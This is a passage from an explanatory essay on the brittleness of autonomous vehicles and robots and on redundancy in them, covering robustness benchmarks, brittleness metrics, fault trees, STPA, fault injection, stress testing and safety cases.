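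The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian by carrying out this safety manoeuvre. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side-on collision but dangerous when someone is under the car. The software chose to pull over based on the same faulty perception that had contributed to the crash, so the fallback wasn't independent of the system it was supposed to back up. A car that has lost track of its surroundings may also lack the information it needs to stop safely.

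Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends keeping the car still after a suspected collision with a person until someone has checked. In the Cruise case, the wait would have been very short, because remote assistants were connected to the car's video within five seconds of the impact, although the car was already pulling over by then. But staying still can do harm, for instance on a railway crossing or in rising water. It also depends on an assistant being available, which Waymo could not always ensure during the San Francisco power cut.

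### Spare capacity

Graceful extensibility is Woods's term for a system's ability to stretch when it meets a surprise. It depends on having capacity in reserve, and nobody has to know in advance what the surprise will be. Woods argues that every unit in a system has a finite capacity to adapt, so the system needs a way to detect when one unit is running out and let neighbouring units help.

The easiest safety margin for a car to keep is extra time to react. The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet ahead, a distance the car covered in about 0.8 seconds. At 10 mph, the car would have taken nearly 1.5 seconds to cover it and needed less than a third of the distance to brake. Slowing down when the pedestrian stopped in the next lane would have given the car this margin regardless of what happened next.

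Marron and colleagues propose building in such behaviour through general rules, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". A rule like this covers many surprises, but it can also fail. The car in San Antonio slowed down when it should have stopped. On a busy freeway, slowing sharply can cause a crash.

Marron and colleagues also propose measures beyond spare parts. A robot could carry more sensors than its normal work requires, so that it can examine an unknown object and find out, for example, that it is an empty box. A taxi that can't finish a trip could call another one for its passenger. A car could also copy other drivers. During the 2011 tsunami in Japan, motorists turned round when they saw the wave, and some probably turned because the cars in front had done so. Copying fails when the other drivers are mistaken, as when a line of them follows one another into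 a flood. Marron and colleagues collected these ideas from discussions with scientists and engineers and from a student workshop, and they offer examples rather than test results.

Spare capacity also costs money while it sits idle. Waymo could employ enough remote assistants to handle an event like the San Francisco power cut, but most of them would have little to do for the rest of the year.

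## How is brittleness measured, and how brittle are learned systems?

Before adding spare capacity, a designer needs to know how fast a system's performance falls once conditions leave the range it was built for. Engineers can measure this by making the conditions steadily worse and plotting the system's performance. In 1999, three researchers proposed a way to turn such a curve into a single number.

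### Hardness and ductility

*Brittle System Analysis*, by Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, takes its terms from materials science. A system's tolerance is the range of conditions in its specification. Hardness is the system's performance inside that range and ductility is its performance outside it, each measured as an area under the performance curve. Brittleness is hardness divided by ductility.

Two hypothetical delivery drones are built for winds of up to 10 metres per second and tested in winds of up to 20. The high-performing drone completes 99% of its deliveries in the winds it was built for, but above that range its success rate falls linearly to zero at 12 metres per second. The modest drone completes 90% in the same range, and its success rate then declines steadily to 50% at 20 metres per second.

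| | High-performing drone | Modest drone |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness (0–10 m/s) | 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 | 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 |
| Ductility (10–20 m/s) | 0.5 × 0.99 × 2 = 0.99 | 0.70 × 10 = 7.0 |
| Brittleness | 10 | 1.3 |

The better choice depends on the weather. Bush and colleagues weight hardness by the probability that conditions stay within tolerance and ductility by the probability that they don't. They also weight each by how useful the performance is to the user. Suppose winds above the limit are spread evenly between 10 and 20 metres per second. If every delivery is worth the same, the high-performing drone is better if the wind exceeds the limit less than 13% of the time. If deliveries in high winds are worth ten times as much, perhaps because they carry medicine to people cut off by a storm, that threshold drops to about 1.5%.

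The ratio has two weaknesses. It depends on where testing stops, so if the engineers had tested only up to 12 metres per second, the modest drone's brittleness would have been 5.2 instead of 1.3. It also doesn't measure how sudden the drop is. A drone that declines steadily from 99% at the limit to zero at 20 metres per second has a brittleness of 2, and so does one that stays at 99% up to 15 and then fails completely. Only the second is brittle in Woods's sense, so looking at the whole curve is safer.

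Bush and colleagues also simulated components in a chain, where poor output from one limits the next. The chain performed best with its most brittle component last, where it could affect the fewest others. A driverless car, by contrast, has its neural-network perception at the start. For communications networks, they recommend putting the most brittle component first, so that a message that is going to be lost is lost before the network has carried it most of the way.

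### Two views of learned systems

Missy Cummings, the former regulatory adviser who called for backup remote operations after the San Francisco power cut, considers learned systems brittle because they can do only one of the two kinds of reasoning she describes in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021). In her view, machine learning can reason bottom-up, building a picture of the world from sensor data, but not top-down, using expectations and experience to fill in what the data leave out. A human driver reasons top-down when snow covers part of a lane marking and the driver infers the rest.

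She sorts driving tasks into four levels of rising uncertainty:

- Skills, such as keeping the car between two lane lines.
- Rules, such as stopping at a stop sign.
- Knowledge, such as recognising a stop sign half hidden by leaves.
- Expertise, such as deciding what to do when several signs conflict.

Machine learning does well at the lowest level, which covers most driving, so demonstrations on sunny, well-marked roads look impressive. At the higher levels, it can fail in situations that people find simple. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up too, but it had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the two collided.

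Developers often respond to such failures by collecting more examples. Cummings accepts that pictures of stop signs obscured by leaves may fix that particular problem, but each new sensor or condition requires another large collection.

Andrew Lohn, who doubted that detecting unfamiliar inputs would be enough, also disputed the word "brittle", citing an earlier article by Cummings as one example of its use. The word implies that a system works very well inside its limits and breaks easily outside them. Lohn argued in 2020 that neither was clearly true of neural networks.

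He also compared the performance of image classifiers inside the limits with safety standards. The best classifiers of 2020 got more than one image in 100 wrong even when they were allowed five guesses. The least strict aviation level with a numerical limit permits about one failure in 1,000 hours. A classifier that processes ten images a second would process 36 million in that time, so it would need an accuracy of 0.99999997. The gap in error rates was a factor of several hundred thousand, though the comparison is harsh because it counts every misclassified image as a system failure, whereas a car's camera captures the same pedestrian in many successive images and the car can recover from one mistake.

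To measure performance outside the limits, Lohn took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and degraded them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocking out parts of the picture. Each degradation had ten levels of strength. He then tested five existing networks that had not been trained for such images.

Most of the curves fell gradually. Under one kind of blur, accuracy declined in a roughly straight line and then levelled off far above random guessing. Many small blocks, like snowflakes, reduced accuracy more than one large block covering the same share of the picture. Two of the networks coped well with changes in brightness and two others with noise. Lohn concluded that the decline was not starkly different from that of people, but he tested no people, and an earlier study he cites had found humans better on most kinds of degradation. Because two kinds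 of noise were harder for the networks than for people, he also used a milder range for them, which makes their curves look gentler.

Cummings and Lohn were partly discussing different things. Blur removes information from a familiar scene, while the lorry in Las Vegas was clearly visible and only its driver's intention was unfamiliar. A gradual decline under blur does not show how a network responds to an unfamiliar situation.

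### Robustness tests since 2025

Newer evidence on degraded photographs further supports Lohn's view. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that vision models now train on huge collections of web images, which probably include every realistic kind of degradation. It therefore introduces six new kinds of distortion. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on these.

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements for a robot arm. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a particular can. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the scene at a time. A model called π0 completed 94% of the original tasks, but only 16% when the main camera's viewpoint changed and 7% when the arm started in a different position. Changing the lighting or the background lowered its success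 rate by only about 15 percentage points.

Further tests suggested that the models had memorised where objects usually were. They mostly coped with extra objects in the scene, but often failed when the target moved. When Fei and colleagues told the models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the models still tended to go for the soup. Cummings would expect such sudden failures in unfamiliar arrangements.

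When the main camera's viewpoint changed, one model with a second camera on the robot's wrist kept a success rate of 60%, while a version without the wrist camera dropped to 17%.

Newer models are better but have the same weak points. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a model that completed 97% of the original tasks and 80% of the altered ones without extra training. It completed 95% under changed lighting but 61% when the arm's starting position changed. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that the best of six models kept an average of 85% across six kinds of change. The model with the highest score on the original tasks fell to 74% on average, and to 40% when the camera moved.

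These tests compare original and altered scenes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varied the strength of each disturbance, testing seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance at three levels. The models completed 79–97% of undisturbed tasks and 40–63% of disturbed ones. The next table shows how much of its normal success rate a model kept in four of the cases.

| Model and disturbance | Mild | Medium | Strong |
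|---|---|---|---|
| TBD-VLA, motion blur | About 68% | About 68% | About 68% |
| π0.5, motion blur | 67% | 36% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, motion blur | 61% | 29% | 2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, distracting instruction | 0.5% | Near zero | Near zero |

Blur beyond the mild level barely affected one model, but the same kind of blur disabled two others. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two-thirds of its success rate when the instruction was ambiguous or contained typos, but it failed almost completely under the mildest distraction. Even a single model therefore can't be labeled simply "brittle" or "not brittle".

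Testing whether reasoning helps is a direct test of Cummings's explanation. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) compares a reasoning model, which works through a problem before acting, with published results for π0.5. On the two kinds of change where π0.5 succeeded about 96% of the time, the reasoning model scored 73% and 60%. On the two where π0.5 scored 0.75% and 21%, the reasoning model scored about 57%. The two models closely resemble the two drones, in that one does very well under some changes and badly under others, while the other does moderately well under all of them.

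The robot tests lend support to Cummings's description of sudden failure, but her claim that machine learning cannot reason about unfamiliar situations looks weaker. She restated that claim in February 2026 in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, writing that pattern recognition "is not actual reasoning". However, part of her evidence about language models comes from tests of GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

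Her paper also analyses driverless-car crashes in California in 2023. It attributes 50% to possible false detections, where the car braked for nothing and another vehicle hit it from behind, and 33% to unexpected actions by other people. Missed detections and bad plans account for the other 17%. She finds the 50% worrying because only about 30% of human drivers' crashes are of this type. But a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that these crashes happen more often. If a driver who is hit from behind in 30 of 100 crashes avoided 40 of the other 70, the share would rise to 50%. Braking for nothing on an ordinary street is also a failure within the conditions the car was designed for, which fits Lohn's complaint about unreliability better than it fits brittleness.

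### Failure-rate targets by distance

Safety standards set one permitted failure rate for a function, whatever the conditions. Lohn proposed setting a separate rate for each of five levels of departure from the training data, ranging from "in-distribution" to "very far". Certifiers would estimate how often the system will encounter inputs at each level, decide how well it must perform on them, and test it on real or artificial examples.

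Suppose a robotaxi company may have no more than ten serious failures in a million trips, and it allows two at each level.

| Distance from training data | Trips per million | Permitted failure rate | Failure-free test trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 900,000 | 1 in 450,000 | 1,350,000 |
| Near | 90,000 | 1 in 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Somewhat far | 9,000 | 1 in 4,500 | 13,500 |
| Far | 900 | 1 in 450 | 1,350 |
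| Very far | 100 | 1 in 50 | 150 |

The last column applies the earlier rule for 95% confidence, three divided by the failure rate. The target allows a much higher failure rate in strange conditions because the car seldom meets them, so the tests there are short if engineers can stage the conditions. But a brittle car would still miss the target. If it failed on half of the 1,000 "far" and "very far" trips, those 500 failures alone would be 50 times the total allowed.

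The frequencies in the second column are the weak point. If "very far" trips are ten times as common as the company thought, a car that meets every target has 28 failures per million instead of ten. This frequency is hard to estimate because developers know least about these conditions.

There is also no agreed scale for how far an input lies from a set of data. Statisticians have several formulas for this distance, but Lohn suspected that certifiers might have to rely on qualitative levels. The LIBERO-Plus tests support his caution. New background textures alter a large part of an image, but they lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 5 points, while a new starting position for the arm lowered it by 60. Distance also depends on the model. A snowy photograph may be far from the training data of a 2015 network but well within the data of one trained on the web, so each model, and each retrained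 version, would need its own scale.

### Five measures of reliability

A degradation curve records how often a system is right, but other properties matter when it is wrong. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, funded a Stanford team that measured five properties together. Its summary illustrates them with software that looks for tumours in medical images:

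- Accuracy on familiar data, such as images from the scanner that supplied the training images.
- Accuracy on slightly different data, such as images from another hospital's scanner.
- Detection of unfamiliar inputs, such as a type of tumour that was not in the training data.
- Calibration, which means that the software's confidence matches its results. Of the images to which it gives less than a 1% chance of a tumour, fewer than 1% should contain one.
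- Resistance to tampering, when someone alters an image to fool the software.

*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) measured these properties in more than 500 models that identified animals, cancer or land use in images. For most pairs of properties, models' scores on one predicted less than 20% of the variation in their scores on the other, so a developer who tests only accuracy learns little about the rest. However, models that coped well with slightly different data also tended to be better calibrated.

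Some techniques improved only one property. For example, training on tampered images made models harder to fool but reduced their accuracy on the animal pictures. Other techniques, such as starting from a model already trained on a large general collection of images, improved more than one property. CSET's summary says that adding edited copies of the training images did not clearly improve calibration, but the technical paper reports some of its largest calibration gains from this technique. The finding that improving one property does not improve others is therefore less absolute than the summary suggests.

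Combining the outputs of several models, a form of redundancy, improved every property except the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and adding a fifth model to four helped little. Calibration often worsened when the data changed, so a voter that weights channels by their confidence may give a channel too much weight when that channel is most likely to be wrong.

Corso and colleagues also averaged the five scores into one, which they acknowledge loses detail. A model that scores 0.9 on four properties and zero on detecting unfamiliar inputs averages 0.72, the same as a model that scores 0.72 on all five. They set no pass mark because acceptable failure rates differ so much between fields such as aviation and medicine, so the scores can be used to rank models but not to show that any of them is safe enough.

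### Combinations and averages

Most robustness tests change one condition at a time, but darkness, snow and a dirty camera can occur together on a winter evening. Fei and colleagues propose a way to measure whether two disturbances make each other worse. Suppose a robot succeeds on 95% of normal tasks, 80% in dim light and 60% with a moved camera. If the two effects are independent, it should succeed on 0.80 × 0.60 / 0.95, or about 51%, when both occur. A lower success rate means that the combination adds difficulty that testing each disturbance separately would not have revealed.

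The number of trials grows quickly when disturbances are tested in combination. Chen and colleagues' benchmark has 22 disturbances at three levels each, which gives 66 settings and 13,200 trials per model. Testing every pair at every combination of levels would take 2,079 settings and 415,800 trials, and testing triples would take many more.

An average can also hide a model's near-total failure. Under motion blur, the seven models in that benchmark kept an average of 46% of their normal success rate, but individual models kept between 2% and 69%.

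The same problem affects the curve for a single model, including the gradual curves in Lohn's experiment. Suppose a network classifies each of 100 photographs correctly up to some level of blur, which varies by photograph, and incorrectly beyond it. If ten photographs reach their limit at each of ten levels, average accuracy falls steadily by ten percentage points per level, even though the network fails suddenly on every photograph. A pedestrian's safety in fog depends on when an approaching car's network fails to recognize that pedestrian, and average accuracy does not show this.

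Two networks with identical curves may fail on the same photographs or on different ones. A designer choosing a backup therefore has to test both networks on the same degraded images and count the failures they share.

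## How is brittleness assessed before release?

Engineers can count the failures that two channels share only once both channels work. They can look for shared weaknesses much earlier, while the system is still only a specification, and they keep looking until the release decision. For example, a driverless car might have a camera channel and a lidar channel, each with its own detection software. Either channel can report a pedestrian. Both take the time from the same clock, discard detections that the same map places off the road, and pass the rest to the same tracker, which works out where each object is heading.

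### Specification: unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson treats safety as a control problem and built system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on that idea. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps.

1. **Decide what to prevent.** Analysts list the losses that matter, such as death or injury, and then the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For the imaginary car, one hazard is that it does not keep a safe distance from a person. "The lidar fails" does not count as a hazard, because a hazard may not name a component. The analysts then reverse each hazard to get a constraint: the car must keep a safe distance from people.
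2. **Draw the control structure.** The drawing records which part commands which, and what feedback each receives. The planner commands the brakes, and everything it knows about pedestrians comes from the tracker.
3. **List the unsafe commands.** The car might fail to brake for a pedestrian, brake on an empty road with a lorry close behind, brake too late, or release the brakes before the pedestrian has crossed.
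4. **Work out why each could happen.** The planner might not brake because the clock has jumped and the tracker has put the pedestrian in the wrong place. The map might predate a new crossing, so that the software discards correct detections from both channels. The brakes might also fail to carry out a correct command.

Engineers turn these explanations into requirements and tests, such as a requirement that the car slow down if the clock loses synchronisation. An analysis that starts from broken parts could easily omit the old map, because no part has broken in that case. Engineers can also see from the drawing, before estimating any probabilities, that both channels reach the planner through one tracker.

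Hazard analysis can take fairly little staff time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and catching these at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns an online service rather than a vehicle.

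The fourth step depends heavily on what the analysts can imagine. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal procedure, partly to help newcomers who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Newer car designs may also make the second step harder, because they may have no separate tracker to draw. *UniSTPA* (2025) notes that most STPA studies of driving cover separate modules, whereas some cars now use an end-to-end system that learns to turn sensor data into driving decisions.

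### Specification: known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for functional insufficiencies, sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | A pedestrian on a marked crossing at noon | An odd vehicle that the car would handle correctly |
| **Hazardous** | A low sun that blinds the camera while spray weakens the lidar's returns | The backwards-facing pickup in Phoenix, until two Waymo cars hit it |

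Developers try to shrink both hazardous groups. They can deal with a known hazard by changing the design or by narrowing the operational design domain, for instance by keeping the car off the road at sunset. They have to find unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and road tests before they can deal with them.

Nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states that no possible cause can be ruled out for most hazardous behaviours of Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. It relies on statistical validation to assess the remaining risk, but this needs impractically long tests when the permitted failure rate is very low.

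ISO 21448 also leaves malfunctions to a separate standard, ISO 26262. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) places hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and interference from the environment under ISO 21448. Some problems combine the two. For example, a slightly twisted camera or light fog might be harmless on its own, but together they could hide a pedestrian. If one team analyses faults and another analyses weather, each may reasonably find its own part acceptable, and the combined hazard may be missed.

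### Design: the fault tree

A fault tree works backwards from an accident. For the imaginary car, the event at the top is "the car does not brake for a pedestrian". An event above an AND gate occurs only if every branch below it fails, while one failed branch is enough under an OR gate.

A designer who thinks of the two channels as separate joins them with an AND gate. Suppose that each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and that, in a million encounters, the clock causes 5 misses, the map 15 and the tracker 40. Each channel then fails about 1,060 times in a million, and squaring that rate gives a joint failure rate of about 1.1 in a million.

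This calculation is wrong because it treats the clock, map and tracker as if each channel had its own. Write *A* for a miss by the camera's detector, *B* for a miss by the lidar's detector, and *S* for a fault in any shared part. The car fails if

(*A* or *S*) and (*B* or *S*),

which is logically the same as

*S* or (*A* and *B*).

The shared parts contribute 60 failures in a million, and the two detectors together contribute 1. The total of 61 in a million is 54 times the first answer. In the corrected tree, the clock, map and tracker each sit directly under the top event, joined by an OR gate, and only the detectors remain under an AND gate.

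A third sensor that feeds the same tracker would lower the total only from 61 to 60 in a million. A much cruder backup would do better if it avoided the shared parts. Suppose the designers add an emergency brake that responds to raw lidar readings and has its own timer, but doesn't use the map or tracker. Suppose also that it misses one pedestrian in 100 even when the lidar detector works. After a shared fault, the car fails only if this brake fails too, which cuts the 60 to about 0.7. The joint misses stay at 1 if we cautiously assume that the emergency brake also misses any pedestrian the lidar detector misses. The total falls to about 1.7, although the crude brake would also stop for some harmless objects.

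### Design: the search for shared causes

The arithmetic is easy once the fault tree includes every shared part, but engineers have to find those parts first. Aviation's guide to safety assessment, ARP4761, describes three ways to find them. In a zonal analysis, engineers check which parts are next to each other in the aircraft. In a particular-risks analysis, they consider events that could damage several systems at once, such as a tyre or engine bursting. In a common-mode analysis, they go through a checklist for each AND gate in the fault tree, looking for anything that could make the failures it combines happen together, such as shared software, a shared specification or the same maintenance error. They then either justify treating those failures as independent or change the design.

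ISO 26262's version is called dependent-failure analysis and covers both common-cause failures and cascades. It provides the evidence of independence that a carmaker needs to split a strict requirement between two channels. Engineers look for shared power supplies and clocks, shared information, identical components, and surroundings that could harm both channels. In the imaginary car, they should identify the clock and tracker as shared resources and the map as shared information.

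Leveson and Thomas describe a cascade of failures involving an airliner's lithium-ion batteries. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. A ventilation system should have removed the smoke, but the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered it.

These analyses suit parts that either work or break. Hugues and Cancila (2022), in *Increasingly-Autonomous CPS*, point out that ARP4761 and ISO 26262 usually treat faults as combinations of basic events, each with a probability, whereas training data define many functions of an autonomous system. An engineer cannot easily assign a probability to the event that both detectors learned from photographs with too few wheelchairs. That event won't be in the tree unless somebody asks what the two sets of training data have in common.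 Fog and low sun will also be missing until an engineer adds them as conditions.

### Testing: fault injection

Once the software runs, engineers can test their assumptions about a fault by causing it deliberately. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) ran driving software on the kind of small computer a robot or car might carry and connected it to a simulated world. They delayed the timestamps on camera images, and the software dropped images that arrived too late. The table gives the share of simulated trips that one system completed.

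| Camera images dropped | Following another vehicle | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 97.1% |
| 2% | 99.6% | 87.5% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 54.6% |

A timing fault that hardly affects one manoeuvre makes another fail nearly half the time, so testing the imaginary car's clock only during steady driving would be misleading. The system in the experiment used only cameras, so the results don't show how much a lidar could have compensated. In a separate experiment with both sensors, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) delayed only the lidar data, by five frames. The fused detector placed objects near their past positions and missed some altogether.

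Preparing such tests by hand is slow, so Yuan and Kurdahi trained a language model to write them. They estimate the model cuts preparation time 72-fold. About 96% of the model's test programs for this system compiled, and 93% of those ran. The tests reproduced the main trends but not every number. With 10% of images dropped, for example, they gave a success rate of 62% for overtaking instead of 55%.

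Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested Baidu's Apollo software, which fuses camera and lidar data. They simulated 16 kinds of camera fault and eight kinds of lidar fault in 100 driving scenarios each. They ran each scenario with and without the fault, and counted a safety violation only if the fault-free run had none. Violations included collisions, blocking traffic, breaking traffic rules and failing to arrive. A search program varied each fault to find its most harmful form.

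A misaligned camera caused an average of 0.6 violations, while a misaligned lidar caused 95. Apollo's lidar compensated well for a misaligned camera, but its camera could not do the same for a misaligned lidar. Strong light, which overexposes the camera and saturates the lidar at the same time, also greatly increased violations. Unexpectedly, a fault in the camera's colour balance turned green lights red and yellow lights green.

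The researchers reproduced more than 60% of the violations with a real car. Finding the violations took many simulations, because the search covered 24,000 cases (24 kinds of fault, 100 scenarios and ten repetitions) and tried several versions of the fault in each.

Researchers still have to choose which faults to add, but a free toolkit from Possenti and colleagues can save them some effort by adding 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity.

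### Testing: combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing aims to cover every combination of a few conditions in as few tests as possible. It works because each test covers many combinations at once. Three yes-or-no conditions can combine in eight ways, but four tests are enough to include every possible pair of settings:

| Test | Dark | Clock late | Map outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
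| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The saving grows quickly as conditions are added. Thirty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a billion ways, but eight well-chosen tests cover every pair. However, the four tests in the table would not reveal a failure that occurs only when it is dark, the clock is late and the map is outdated.

The case for testing small combinations of conditions rests on studies of past failures. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined failure reports from several kinds of software and counted how many conditions it took to trigger each failure. In a NASA database system, 67% of the failures took only one condition, and 93% took at most two. No failure in their data took more than six. They studied conventional software, and a neural network that reacts to thousands of pixels together may behave differently.

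Driving researchers have adopted the approach anyway. *WM-Cov* (2026) measures how many pairs of features a set of simulated drives has covered, because driving failures often occur when a situation and a behaviour interact. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a further step, in which testers choose combinations of ranges, then draw exact speeds or distances at random from within them. Neither step determines which conditions to include. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the objection that such methods have no systematic way to determine what coverage would be meaningful.

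*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) shows mathematically that spreading tests evenly over many kinds of scenario can also be worse than sampling ordinary driving at random. If a developer divides 1,000 tests equally among 20 kinds of scenario, each gets 50. That is better for finding a weakness in roadworks, which might make up 1% of the car's driving and so get only about ten tests in a random sample. But it is worse for finding a weakness at ordinary junctions, which might make up 30% and get about 300.

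### Testing: searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing replaces a fixed list of tests with a program that learns how to make an autonomous car fail. In a simulated drive, the program adds a small error to what the car perceives at each moment. It earns more reward for errors that are likely to occur in practice. If the drive ends without a collision, the program receives a penalty that grows with how far the car stayed from hitting anything. Over many drives, it learns which plausible sequences of errors lead to a crash.

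Searches for a system's failures often looked only for the most severe ones. In 2023, engineers at MIT developed a sampling program that looked for a range of likely failures and suggested repairs. MIT News (2023) reports that they tried it on simulated power grids, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a team of rescue drones and a robot arm.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Most earlier searches for rare driving failures had used simple research models of a driver. In the paper's main scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The study compared random errors with two search programs, adaptive stress testing and a diffusion-based program that learns to generate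 many different dangerous sequences.

| Method | Simulated drives | Collisions | Time | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | 26 hours | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 284 | 5.5 hours | $0.02 |
| Diffusion model | 300 | 9 | 3.9 hours | $0.52 |

Each search program had first trained on 1,000 drives, which took about 9 hours for adaptive stress testing and 13 for the diffusion model. The costs cover only rented computing, not engineers' time or the simulator.

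The program chose the errors to cause a crash, so the 284 collisions do not mean that the truck crashes on 95% of such occasions. The 2,000 clean drives show, with 95% confidence, only that the truck collides in no more than about one drive in 670. Adaptive stress testing tended to find the same kind of crash repeatedly, using unlikely errors. The diffusion model's nine crashes were more varied and involved much more likely errors. Four of the nine became physically unavoidable, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

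For the imaginary car, a search like this would show how large an error in the tracker's output the planner can tolerate. It would not show whether a faulty clock could produce such an error, because the program adds errors after the stage the clock affects. To test that, an engineer would have to extend the simulation back to the sensors, and each simulated drive would take longer and use more computing. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) saves simulation time in another way, by finding near misses in earlier drives and making small changes from those points onward.

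### What each method can reveal

| Method | Interdependence | Complexity | Unanticipated conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Yes, if the drawing includes the link | Unsafe interactions, but rarely exact sequences | Some, because analysts start from the hazard |
| Fault trees and dependent-failure analysis | Yes, their main use | Little | Little |
| Fault injection | The effects of a chosen fault | Some | Surprising effects, but not new causes |
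| Combinatorial testing | Only if the shared part is on the list | Yes, for small combinations | New combinations of listed conditions |
| Adaptive stress testing | Only within the simulated parts | Yes, including sequences | New sequences of simulated events |

The dive of Qantas Flight 72 illustrates the difference between the last two rows. It required two false sensor spikes 1.2 seconds apart. A list with the condition "sensor 1 gives a false spike" would probably not have exposed the flaw. A search program that could add a spike at any moment might have found the right interval, but only in a simulation that allowed spikes to repeat.

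Evidence that the methods find different hazards is mixed. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods had found and many more, often involving software, and at much lower cost. They developed or promote the method, and they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. Sulaman and colleagues (2019), however, got similar results when they applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method that examines how each component could fail, to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) gives a preliminary expert rating that STPA can cover technical faults, human error and functional insufficiencies, but reports no known use of FMEA for functional insufficiencies.

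All these methods depend on what analysts list or simulators represent. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry engineers doubted whether the scenarios researchers generated were realistic, because even a simple traffic situation has a great many variables.

Simulators can also give different results for the same test. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, ran a lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. Across three lane-keeping systems, only 47% of the failures they found with a single simulator also occurred in the others. When they searched with two simulators together, the figure rose to 70%.

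Testing in three simulators is a form of redundancy, and it has the usual weakness that all three can share the same flaw. If they all omit the glare from a wet road, none of them will reveal a failure caused by that glare. A failure that appears in only one simulator might also be genuine, if only that simulator models its cause.

### The release decision

Before release, the developer brings this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them. Part of the case for the imaginary car might look like this:

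| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the ways in which the car could fail to brake for a pedestrian | STPA and the ISO 21448 scenarios | Conditions that nobody listed |
| No single shared part can stop the car from braking | Fault tree and dependent-failure analysis | Links missing from the drawings |
| The car slows down safely if its clock fails | Fault injection with late timestamps | Kinds of clock fault that nobody injected |
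| The planner tolerates realistic tracking errors | Adaptive stress testing | Whether the simulated errors are realistic |

The fault tree shows why the second claim is false for the original design. The claim may be true with the emergency brake, provided that the brake does not depend on the clock, map or tracker.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. The National Academies explain that this case must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, including claims about design decisions, risk assessments and tests. The standard has long lists of hazards and pitfalls that developers must consider, but it sets no required test distance or accident rate. An independent assessor checks the case, and developers keep it up to date after release as they change the product and learn from its use.

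A safety case can also give false assurance. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. In an official review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed the aircraft was already safe. Leveson has warned that developers who set out to prove a system safe tend to look for evidence that it is safe. The doubts in the last column of the table are therefore as important to a reviewer as the evidence.

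British regulators discussed what they expect from such cases at a workshop in 2024. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report that a case should state its assumptions about the system and its surroundings, cover fallback modes as well as normal operation, and include tests that demonstrate the independence of the AI and the safety system. A reviewer of the imaginary car could examine its claim of independence with these questions:

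- **Which causes does the claim cover?** Separate power supplies protect against an electrical fault but not against fog.
- **What does each reading pass through on its way to the brakes?** Tracing the path reveals the clock, map and tracker.
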